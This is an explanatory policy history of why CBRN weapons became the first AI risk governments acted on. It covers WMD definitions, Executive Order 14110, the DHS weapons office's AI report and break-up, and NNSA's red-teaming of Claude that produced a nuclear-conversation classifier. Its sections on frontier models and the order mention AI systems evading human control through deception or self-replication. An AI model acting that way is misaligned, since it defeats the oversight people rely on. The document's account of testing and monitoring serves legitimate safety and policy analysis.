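# Why chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons became the AI danger governments adopted first

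## What CBRN means in government, and the claim about AI

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Governments use the abbreviation for these weapons, for the materials that go into them, and for the work of the soldiers, inspectors, scientists and emergency crews who deal with either. Most large states employed such people long before anyone worried that a chatbot might help a terrorist. When governments began to write rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in 2023, help with CBRN weapons was among the first dangers for which they set definite conditions. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 gave several existing weapons offices a share of the work. A popular explanation is that AI policy took up CBRN early because these offices already existed. Judging that explanation requires knowing how four such different hazards came to be grouped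 together.

### Four hazards, one label

A chemical weapon is a toxic compound used against living tissue. A biological weapon is a microorganism spread on purpose to cause disease. The line between radiological and nuclear is less obvious. CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, reproduces a German definition in which "nuclear" covers nuclear fuels and the effects of chain reactions, and "radiological" covers all other radioactive substances. A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with an ordinary explosive, usually counts as radiological because it contaminates a place without a chain reaction.

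Officials began to group these weapons within months of the first atomic bombs. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and of other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments wrote the first formal definition of weapons of mass destruction (WMD). It covered atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) explains that the commission, which dealt with conventional arms, wanted to mark off what lay outside its mandate.

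For the next four decades the phrase almost always meant nuclear weapons. According to Enemark, the meaning widened as the Cold War ended. President George H. W. Bush seems to have had mainly chemical weapons in mind when he used the phrase at the United Nations in 1989. President Clinton's 1998 national security strategy used the abbreviation WMD 31 times.

Armies, meanwhile, kept changing their abbreviation for these weapons. *The Chemical Corps' Conversion From NBC To CBRN* (Hauer, 2007) is an account from inside the US Army branch that handles these hazards. The Corps took on biological warfare in 1942 and radiological warfare in 1949, and the Army settled on "CBR" in September 1951. In the mid-1970s the Corps started to move to "NBC", for nuclear, biological and chemical, which left out radiological. "CBRN" came into use around 2000 and entered Army doctrine on 26 August 2005. NATO switched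 at about the same time. Its glossary had "NBC" in the title in November 2004, and the July 2006 edition spelled out all four hazards (NATO, 2006).

The R returned after an absence, but for a new reason. Hauer names three events of the 1990s that made the old label too narrow. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the open-air destruction of chemical rockets at Khamisiyah in Iraq released a low-level cloud of chemical agent. In 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. In Bosnia, soldiers trained for a massive Soviet chemical strike had to search for production and storage sites and map the hazards around them. "CBRN" covered toxic industrial chemicals and radioactive material that somebody might scatter, as well as weapons a state had built for war.

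The Soviet collapse left weapons, laboratories and specialists spread over several new, poor states. The US Congress responded in 1991 with a programme still known as Nunn–Lugar, after the two senators who sponsored it, and later officially named Cooperative Threat Reduction. The United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons and to give weapons scientists new work, and Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear arms on their soil. The programme dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological legacies together. It became a large part of counter-proliferation, the government work of stopping states and groups from acquiring such weapons.

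After the attacks of September 2001, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States that autumn, this work expanded quickly. The White House issued a National Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction in December 2002. The Proliferation Security Initiative, under which participating states commit to intercepting shipments of WMD materials, followed in 2003, and the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on the spread of these weapons in 2004. That October the US Army activated a command for CBRN and high-yield explosive hazards, which Hauer describes as a "one-stop shop". In January 2005 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made US Strategic Command the lead military command for combating WMD (Carus 2012, *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*). The Army then renamed the jobs of its specialist officers and enlisted soldiers, retitled their courses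 and began to rewrite the field manuals. These smaller changes may have done as much to make the work permanent. By 2007 a soldier could have a career in CBRN. In 2008 a commission that Congress had set up judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013.

### The objection to the label

Rumsfeld's order assigned responsibility for WMD to a military command when the government had no agreed definition of the term. Seth Carus, a scholar at the US National Defense University, found more than 40 definitions with some official or semi-official standing. According to Enemark's summary of an earlier edition of Carus's survey, nearly all of them fall into five groups. The first covers only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second adds radiological weapons, the third also adds high explosives, and the fourth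 also adds other means of mass disruption, such as cyberattacks. The fifth defines WMD by effect, as any weapon that kills large numbers of people.

US criminal law defines "weapon of mass destruction" very broadly. A court convicted Timothy McVeigh of using one for blowing up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truckload of fertiliser explosive, and Richard Reid pleaded guilty to a similar charge over a bomb in his shoe. The Defense Department's dictionary has a much narrower definition. According to Franklin (2019), in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, it reserves the term for CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". Under that definition, a single chemical shell is a CBRN weapon but not a weapon of mass destruction.

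Christian Enemark, a scholar of security policy, wants to drop the term "WMD". He thinks that only nuclear weapons reliably cause mass destruction, that biological weapons might, and that chemical weapons are not comparable. He bases this mostly on the historical record. *Unconventional weapons*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes the same point by noting that the term covers both a thermonuclear warhead that can destroy a city and an artillery shell that might kill a few dozen people.

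| Event | Means | Deaths, as Enemark gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Nuclear | 68,000 |
| Tokyo air raid, March 1945 | Conventional firebombs | About 100,000 |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Chemical and conventional munitions together | Up to 5,000 |
| Soviet military facility, 1979 | Accidental release of anthrax | About 70 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Chemical (sarin) | 13 |
| US anthrax letters, 2001 | Biological | 5 |
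| Oregon salad bars, 1984 | Biological (salmonella) | 0, with 751 people ill |

Enemark's figure for Hiroshima is low; estimates of deaths through the end of 1945 reach about 140,000. Even with his figure, the gap between the nuclear row and the chemical and biological ones is enormous. The firebombing of Tokyo shows that conventional weapons can't simply be ranked as the least deadly. Enemark adds that only two or three per cent of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front in the First World War died.

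The record of past use is weaker evidence about biological weapons than about chemical weapons, which have a long history of use in war. Biological attacks have been few, mostly small and often incompetent, so they are little guide to what a contagious agent might do if somebody released it with skill. Natural pandemics have killed millions. Enemark accepts that mass casualties are possible in theory but calls them the least likely outcome. He also criticises a much-cited 1993 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment, in which anthrax could rival a hydrogen bomb, because it rests on assumptions that the office itself described as somewhat arbitrary. He is right about the estimate, but its weakness leaves the upper end of the biological risk uncertain and does not show that it is low.

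The objection has more force when applied to policy. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, officials spoke of one "WMD threat". A 2004 report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which Enemark cites, found that this conflated a high likelihood that Iraq had chemical weapons with a complete lack of evidence that it had nuclear ones. In *The End of “WMD”*, Cirincione (2005) announced that Carnegie's reference book on these weapons would stop using the phrase because it "confuses officials, befuddles the public" and supports policies that better assessments would not.

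Enemark also makes a practical objection, that military teams trained for all WMD are useful mainly after a chemical attack. Nobody can undo a nuclear explosion, and doctors and nurses will be the first to notice a covert release of germs, days later. Prevention differs too. Guarding rare materials and intercepting shipments at sea can help hold back a nuclear programme, but most disease agents occur in nature and in many laboratories, and what spreads is largely the knowledge of individual scientists, which customs officers cannot intercept. In 2009, five members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board complained of the "nuclearization of biology", meaning the use of nuclear controls in a field they do not fit.

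### Why the label has lasted

The case for a shared label is organisational. A team that arrives at an abandoned factory, or at a subway station full of coughing passengers, does not know which hazard it faces, so it needs people who can check for several. Shared protective equipment, training grounds and planning staff also cost less than four separate sets. NATO's policy on CBRN defence (2022) covers equipment, medical management, protection and training under the one heading. A single heading gives a finance ministry one programme to fund and other departments one office to contact. These reasons hold even if the four weapons are not equally deadly, as long as the people who deal with them gain something by working together. Enemark's point about military teams suggests that they gain less on the biological side than the organisation charts imply.

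Carus argues that getting rid of "WMD" is probably no longer possible, because the term appears in several arms-control treaties and is now part of American political speech. Enemark answers that political habits do change. The 2010 US security strategy used the full phrase six times and never used the abbreviation. He adds that many treaties and resolutions either define the term, in which case the definition could replace it, or leave it so vague that a plain list of weapons would improve them. Michelle Bentley objects on different grounds. Her book *Weapons of Mass Destruction and US Foreign Policy* treats WMD as a term whose meaning political language constructs, so comparing death tolls cannot settle what it means. Enemark repeated his case in a 2012 rejoinder to her, *The Unfinished Business of Abandoning WMD*.

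The term "CBRN" avoids part of this dispute because it is a list, close to the one Enemark would substitute, and does not imply mass destruction. It still reflects the habit of planning for all four hazards together, which AI policy adopted along with the acronym.

### Frontier models, uplift, triggers and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models are awkward to fit into weapons control because the same model drafts letters, writes software and answers chemistry questions, leaving officials no separate weapons product to license or seize. The definition is also awkward to write into law, because a model that led the field in early 2023 is unremarkable by late 2026. Rules therefore tend to rely on something measurable instead, such as the amount of computation a developer uses for training.

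Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Researchers can measure uplift by giving two similar groups a harmless stand-in task, letting one group use the model and the other use ordinary search tools, and comparing the results. In an invented example, 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, or a doubling, and a policy may sound much more alarming depending on which number it cites. Enemark's objection applies here too. A model mostly supplies knowledge and advice, which helps only partly when the main obstacle is a rare material, as with nuclear weapons. The same uplift could matter much more when materials are common and know-how is scarce. A single "CBRN risk" score for a model can hide that difference, just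 as the term "WMD" hid it in the debate over Iraq.

A trigger is a stated condition that, once met, calls for a set response, such as a report to the government, a stronger safeguard, a delayed release or a halt to training. For example, a developer worried that AI might help terrorists could promise that, if tests show a model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, it will not release the model until specified protections are in place. That trigger is loose until somebody decides how much help is substantial. The condition can be based on what a model can do, which is hard to test, or on a stand-in such as training computation, which is easy to count but only roughly related to danger.

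Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. In the CBRN case, a person wants to do harm and the model helps. Loss of control doesn't require anyone to intend harm, because the hazard is the system's own behaviour. It may involve no restricted material, shipment or foreign weapons programme, which are what counter-proliferation staff have spent decades learning to find. The 1948 definition allowed for future weapons, but an AI system that has escaped its operators' control is not obviously a weapon.

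### The claim, and four steps of uptake

The claim is that governments took up CBRN triggers for AI early because staff, law and routines for these weapons already existed. Governments had specialists who could recognise a dangerous answer from a model. Secrecy rules and licensing systems already covered some of the information and equipment involved, and departments were used to dividing such work among themselves. On this account, when the question of AI and nerve agents came up, there were already officials responsible for it.

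The weaker version of the claim is that existing CBRN institutions sped up governments' adoption of these weapons as an AI danger. The stronger version is that governments would not have adopted it without those institutions, or not in the same form. But CBRN weapons may also have been adopted early because they are more frightening than other AI dangers, easier to test for, or easier to explain to a minister. All of these explanations predict early adoption, so timing can't decide among them. Differences among the four hazards are more promising evidence. Nuclear weapons institutions are older and more secretive than those for biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in open journals and university laboratories. If institutions explain the adoption, AI policy should differ between nuclear and biological weapons, and that difference should track their institutions more closely than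 the size of the danger.

"Uptake" also needs pinning down, since it could mean anything from a line in a speech to a cancelled product. No government uses an official scale for this. A workable one has four steps:

1. An official text names the risk.
2. Somebody attaches a testable condition to it.
3. An office gets the task of dealing with it.
4. A response follows when the condition is met.

The order can vary, and an office may well receive a task before anyone has written a test. Naming a risk takes little effort, and a risk can stay at that first step for a very long time. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is an example. Its members promise not to put nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit, but the treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction". Carus believes that the negotiators had the 1948 definition in mind. Enemark doubts that the text clearly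 outlaws biological or chemical weapons in space. The treaty also set up no inspectorate, and no international office has the job of checking satellites for biological weapons before launch.

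## The weapons offices that were given AI tasks

When President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, five US departments and agencies each had a permanent unit for some part of the CBRN problem. Britain had a weapons laboratory older than any of these units. These bodies did very different work, and only some had knowledge that would help evaluate an AI model.

### What each body did before AI

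The newest of these offices was the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office, in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress wrote it into law in 2018, and it absorbed an older office for nuclear detection. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led it from 2023 to 2025, had been a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer at Disney. In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), she said the office mostly trained and equipped other people. Her staff supported five parts of DHS, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the customs officers at ports, and helped police in 15 large cities to detect radioactive material. They also sent out mobile detection teams about 200 times a year. The two biggest deployments of 2024 were to the party conventions in Milwaukee and Chicago. Callahan called this work "left of boom", meaning before an attack. After an attack, the FBI takes over,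 or the Energy Department if the attack is radiological or nuclear.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, is far larger. Since 2000 it has managed the US nuclear stockpile and overseen the laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, whose scientists design the warheads and their components. It also helps other countries secure nuclear material and keeps teams ready to find and disable an improvised device. Its specialists know in detail which answers about nuclear weapons would be dangerous, and they later used that knowledge to test Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The United States has had no equivalent for biology since 1969, when President Nixon ended the offensive biological weapons programme.

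At the State Department, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation handled diplomacy on treaties, the lists of sensitive goods that supplier countries agree on, and the shipping interceptions of the Proliferation Security Initiative. Before the order, it had commissioned a study of the dangers of advanced AI from a small firm, Gladstone AI. The FBI set up its WMD Directorate in 2006 to bring together its investigators, intelligence analysts and technical experts on these weapons. FBI field offices have WMD coordinators, whose work includes getting to know local chemical suppliers and laboratories before anything goes wrong. The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program dates from the 1990s, when Congress told the armed services to combine their separate efforts. It develops and buys masks, suits, detectors and vaccines for troops.

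British expertise is concentrated at Porton Down in Wiltshire, where the War Office began work on chemical warfare in 1916. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, an agency of the Ministry of Defence, now runs the site. Its chemists identified the nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in nearby Salisbury in 2018. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, began work in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2024 it reported that some models had answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they announced that it would work with the defence laboratory to assess the risks of frontier models, but they did not say how much of this work Porton Down would do.

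Britain therefore built a new body for AI and brought weapons scientists to it. Biden went to the existing departments first, partly because the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's new body for testing AI, hardly existed yet. He assigned the CBRN tasks to cabinet secretaries and did not mention the CWMD Office. Callahan said of the main task that the Secretary of Homeland Security "came to us because we are the subject matter experts".

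### Three dangers in Executive Order 14110

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It must perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from those abilities. The order's examples are substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

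All three have equal standing in the definition. The officials who drafted the rest of the order treated them very unequally.

CBRN weapons have their own subsection. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN threats and report to the President. The report had to cover which types of model posed the risk and how the government might oversee them. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to hire the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, to study AI and biosecurity. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to write a framework encouraging companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check both the sequences and the customers. Agencies that fund biology would then require grant holders to buy from sellers who followed the framework.

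The order also gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to produce a plan for developing tools that could test models for dangers including nuclear, biological and chemical ones. A council of government data officers had the same time to write guidelines for checking whether releasing federal data could help somebody develop a CBRN weapon. Developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences faced a reporting threshold a thousand times lower than the general one.

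Cyber operations have a subsection too, though most of it concerns defence. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power and finance, had 90 days to assess how AI might make it more vulnerable. The Treasury had to advise banks, and the Defense Department and DHS had to test AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software. The Secretary of Commerce had the task closest to offensive use, with 90 days to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. These jobs went to departments that already supervised banks, pipelines or computer networks, and DHS already had an agency dedicated to cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

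| Danger | Who received a dedicated task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Homeland Security: report on AI misuse and how to oversee models | 180 days | CWMD Office report, finished in April 2024 |
| CBRN weapons | Defense: contract for a biosecurity study | 120 days | National Academies study, March 2025 |
| CBRN weapons | White House science office: screening of DNA orders | 180 days | Framework, April 2024 |
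| Cyber operations | Commerce: rule on foreign users of cloud computing | 90 days | Proposed rule, January 2024 |
| Cyber operations | Treasury: advice to financial institutions | 150 days | Report, March 2024 |
| Cyber operations | Homeland Security: guidelines for infrastructure operators | 180 days | Guidelines, April 2024 |
| Evasion of human control | Nobody | None | None |

The last row is empty, but the danger does appear in two broader provisions. Companies had to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. As a stopgap until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover a short list of topics, including "the possibility for self-replication or propagation" and a model's use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events. Both are relevant to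 a system that escapes its operators' control.

The other provision, the instruction to write that guidance, covers dual-use foundation models in general. The order's definition of red-teaming includes the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", so a tester could look for deception under that heading. But the drafters named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of the harmful capabilities that NIST's benchmarks should concentrate on. Their list of threats for the Energy Department's testing tools included nuclear proliferation and energy security but not loss of control of the AI itself. The order did not require any department to study how a model might evade oversight, and none of its deadlines or reports to the President concerned that subject.

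This fits the claim that tasks went where offices already existed, but it would also fit if the drafters had found evasion of control harder to turn into an instruction. In 2023 an official could picture a report on AI and bioweapons, with chapters and a list of people to interview. It was much less clear what a 180-day assignment on deceptive models would contain.

The CBRN subsection gives the claim less support. Its opening sentence calls for "a particular focus on biological weapons", and most of its tasks concern biology, where the American government's expertise was scattered and mostly defensive. Nuclear weapons had by far the strongest institution but received little attention there beyond being included in the abbreviation. The Energy Department may have needed no prompting, or the drafters may have focused on what they thought was the greatest danger, regardless of which offices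 were available.

### The CWMD Office's report

The 180-day deadline fell on Saturday 27 April 2024, and the following Monday DHS (2024) announced both its infrastructure guidelines and its CBRN work. At first it released only a fact sheet on CBRN. The full report, which is 24 pages according to MeriTalk, a government technology news service, stayed at the White House until late June. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* attributes its publication to apparent suggestions from presidential advisers.

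Callahan said that her staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then took their findings around the other departments "pretty extensively and repeatedly". An office without contacts in those places would have struggled to complete the job in six months.

The report's main finding about AI at the time, according to Callahan, was that it had "not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". She wanted standards in place before that changed. The report's language about the future was more alarming. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes a passage describing attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks" as a novel risk that wide access to AI may create. Callahan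 described a process of interviews and expert judgement, not experiments measuring uplift, and the finding applies only to the models of early 2024.

The office was more specific about weak points outside the models. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that access to a laboratory was still an obstacle for an attacker, but that cloud laboratories, which customers operate remotely, could let someone develop weapon components unnoticed. The office also pointed to known gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security, which wider use of AI could make more dangerous. It found that practices were uneven across AI companies. Callahan said some had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their ordinary security staff, and some asked her office to examine their systems.

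Despite its title, the report deals mostly with chemical and biological hazards. In *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Callahan told the journalist Scott Nover that this was because AI was further along in chemistry and biology, and because some models had already incorporated chemical and biological information. She added that the Energy Department was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats. The division followed the two departments' expertise. As a result, the public could read and criticise the government's reasoning about AI and biological weapons, but not its secret reasoning about AI and nuclear weapons.

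The recommendations went beyond the models themselves. The office recommended criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as sequences linked to a germ's ability to cause disease, out of the public databases that developers use to train models. It also recommended that sellers of high-risk tools check their customers, and that the law protect people who report a hazard, including one they created by accident. Testers at AI companies would receive training on CBRN threats if they passed background checks. The office also asked for a standard way to release models to outside testers, and for the government to add AI to its existing plans for biodefence and WMD terrorism.

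In one item, the office proposed that the government write test questions for language models and "thresholds for unacceptably dangerous responses", which would have come close to a trigger. FedScoop's reporter could not tell from the text what the proposal would involve. The office had completed the first and third steps of uptake, but it had not set a testable condition for a response.

Callahan preferred giving companies common guidelines and benchmarks to having the government test private models itself. In the early 2000s she had worked with companies that adopted voluntary rules on targeted advertising. Each applied the rules in its own way, and the result was "a race to the bottom". She feared the same would happen with the AI safety promises that leading developers made to the White House in 2023. She sought no new regulation at first, since laws on exports, technology transfer and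 intellectual property already gave officials some control. Her office could revisit the question if gaps turned up.

The recommendations were not binding. A DHS spokesperson said the office would explore how to carry them out through existing coordination groups, and would build AI into its threat assessments and its equipment purchases for others. Callahan expected the AI Safety Institute, which had just hired people to work on chemical and biological threats, to pass the guidance on to companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, seven months after the report came out.

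The office had its own reason to welcome the assignment, because its legal authority was due to lapse in 2023. Callahan said her staff were working on the AI report while they faced closure, and she thought it helped to show Congress the office's "value proposition". An office facing closure gains from a new threat in its field, so existing institutions may have sought AI work as well as being ready to take it on. Even so, the staff did not exaggerate the danger to make their case. They found that AI had not yet made an attack easier, and Callahan told Nover that the work had left her "more sanguine".

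### The break-up of the CWMD Office

The office closed two years later. The law funding DHS for the 2026 fiscal year, enacted on 30 April 2026, divided the office's programmes among other parts of the department. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists where the money went.

| New home | What it received | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Operational support, training, grants to cities, the Biological Support Program | 217 |
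| DHS headquarters | CBRN risk and detection planning, the National Biosurveillance Integration Center | 57 |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, forensics, development of detectors | 54 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation detection, mostly large scanners | 42 |
| Coast Guard, Transportation Security Administration, Secret Service | Portable detectors | 4 |

The administration had proposed a different arrangement. Its budget request for fiscal 2027, released on 3 April, called for a new office inside CISA to house most of the CWMD Office's work, from policy and intelligence analysis to research. The 2026 act, which became law 27 days later, instead divided the work among several agencies. The move to CISA was still only a proposal when the Research Service wrote in June. CISA was not especially well placed to take on the work, since its own staff had shrunk sharply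 in the six months to March.

Patrick Coyle, who writes a specialist blog on chemical security, reports in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) that a civil service coordinator now oversees the scattered work in place of an assistant secretary. He expects this to reduce the work's influence considerably, but he thinks some of the moves make sense, such as giving border officers control of the radiation scanners they use. The statute that created the office had not been repealed, and Coyle wants Congress to rewrite it.

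Callahan had argued against closing the office in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. Her best evidence was about relationships between local leaders in Seattle. She wrote that the city's committees for BioWatch, a national system that samples the air for signs of a biological attack, were the only regular meeting between public health and public safety leaders, and that this group was the first in the country to detect COVID-19. Callahan was defending an office she used to lead, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, offers some independent evidence. Its *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) credited the DHS office with progress on problems that auditors had been raising since 2018 and called for further improvements. In 2018 they had found that DHS had not fully coordinated its chemical defence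 programmes. Dividing the programmes among half a dozen agencies makes coordination even harder.

The practical loss for AI work is the arrangement DHS described in 2024, in which the people who assessed threats worked alongside those who planned and bought equipment. Risk assessment is now at headquarters, grants and training are with the disaster agency, and research is in a third place. Any of the three could take up AI and CBRN, but no office is now responsible for the 2024 report.

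### Biosecurity at the White House

The biological side had already lost much of its coordinating staff. Responsibility for biosecurity has always been spread over many agencies, and by the end of Biden's term a White House team coordinated their work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a reprint of an August 2026 Washington Post article, describes what happened to that team. Three former officials put its size at about 30, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. After Trump returned in January 2025, his administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked exclusively on biosecurity. The administration also closed the pandemic preparedness office and a health security unit at the National Security Council.

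The Daily Beast's *Trump's Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed* draws on the same story to describe the people who filled in. They included a junior fellow without a security clearance, an Air Force doctor who otherwise advised the White House medical office, a part-time researcher and two CIA employees with little background in the field. Most of this comes from former officials, some of them anonymous and plainly unhappy. The administration defended itself with a general statement of commitment, and its spokesman did not answer the Post's questions about staffing.

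The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* argues that a reorganisation does not by itself show that a government is less prepared. A separate office had kept pandemic work apart from the rest of biodefence, and moving that work into the National Security Council brought the two together. The article concedes that staff cuts left fewer officials to handle a biological event.

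The effect on policy is clearest in the screening of DNA orders, one of the few products of Biden's order that would have changed what companies do. Trump cast doubt on the 2024 framework and called for a replacement by August 2025. A year after that deadline, none had appeared. The delay matters because the 2024 framework had a known gap. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that it did not fully deal with customers who split a dangerous order among several sellers, and that sellers cannot see one another's orders.

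By August 2026 the administration was rebuilding. It had reopened the pandemic office in the spring, after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Sara Brenner as the office's director, while the post of global health security coordinator is vacant. The White House was also starting an initiative on biological threats with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. These accounts describe new activity, but none gives the number of people the White House has hired back.

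The order of events counts against the strong version of the institutional claim. Worry about AI and biology grew while the offices shrank, and much of the pressure came from AI companies. OpenAI brought more than 50 government experts to a meeting on biodefence in July 2025, and in 2026 it briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. The concern evidently persisted without a well-staffed White House team, but with so few people to do the work, the replacement framework never came out. Some of the missing experts had moved to other AI work. Steph Guerra, a biologist who had worked on biosecurity at the White House science office, went on to NIST and built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security dangers. By the time of *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview about her latest research, she had left government to work at RAND, which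 published it.

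## Secret knowledge and the testing of models

Biologists work mainly with published knowledge, so one who leaves government, as Guerra did, can go on using most of what she knows. A nuclear weapons designer who changes employers cannot share the most valuable part of his knowledge, because it is secret by law. This difference shaped how AI companies tested their models. Anyone with enough training could judge a chatbot's answers about viruses, but judging the most important answers about nuclear weapons required secret information.

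### Why a company cannot mark the answers

Testing whether a chatbot can help someone build a nuclear weapon means asking it questions and judging the replies, and judging is the harder part. A correct answer could save a bomb-maker years, while a confident wrong one may only waste their time, so the judge has to know whether each answer is correct. The correct answers to the most important questions are classified as Restricted Data.

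Congress created the legal class of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Current federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Most official secrets become secret when an official decides that they should be, but new information that fits this definition counts as secret until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification has ruled on it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

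Taken literally, the definition would cover a lot of ordinary physics, so officials start from a set of presumptions, also in the eCFR. They presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives, even of weapons retired long ago, and the critical steps in making nuclear material are secret. They presume that basic physics, chemistry, biology and medicine are open, as are general descriptions of how nuclear material is made. The director then weighs, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help terrorists or a foreign weapons programme, and whether the public would benefit from it. If there is significant doubt, the director cannot classify the information.

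An engineer at an AI company can therefore check a model's simpler answers against a textbook. To check the harder ones, the engineer needs help from someone with a clearance, who may not be free to give it. US federal regulations (eCFR) forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm the technical accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the publication did. The rule was written for published material, but a chatbot's answer raises the same problem. If a government physicist tells the engineer that one of these harder answers is right, the engineer has learned a secret. Hiring a retired weapons scientist does not help, because the duty of secrecy continues after retirement.

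The law left no obvious alternative to the government testing AI models for nuclear risks, so this work escaped the wider dispute over whether officials should test private companies' models at all. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* quoted both parties in November 2024. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, said that the federal government had "unique expertise" needed for certain risks. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counter-proliferation, said that her agency was "uniquely situated" to do the work. Both had an interest in describing the government's role this way.

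### From a Top Secret cloud to a filter

The work began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started to red-team Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret computing environment that Anthropic had prepared through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such a setting before. Testers could ask sensitive questions there without sending them to a company's ordinary servers. The pilot lasted until February 2025, by which time the testers had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what they found. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document published with that model in May 2025, the company said that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and did not publish the results of NNSA's.

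Axios wondered at the time whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This one did, although Trump revoked Biden's order.

After a year of red-teaming, the two sides turned from measuring the danger to watching for it. Anthropic describes the next steps in some detail:

1. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
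2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email.
3. Using example prompts from NNSA, they generated several hundred artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and the two sides repeated the cycle.

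The first step solved the problem of secrecy because the list gave Anthropic the signs of a dangerous conversation without the knowledge that made it dangerous. Officials have long trained customs officers in a similar way, teaching them which crates to open but not how to build what is inside.

The artificial prompts also dealt with a second restriction, because Anthropic did not want to hand its users' conversations to a weapons agency. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts and gives privacy as the reason for generating them.

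Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running on part of Claude's traffic. The company said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had founded with other leading developers, so they could build similar filters with NNSA's help.

### What the test results establish

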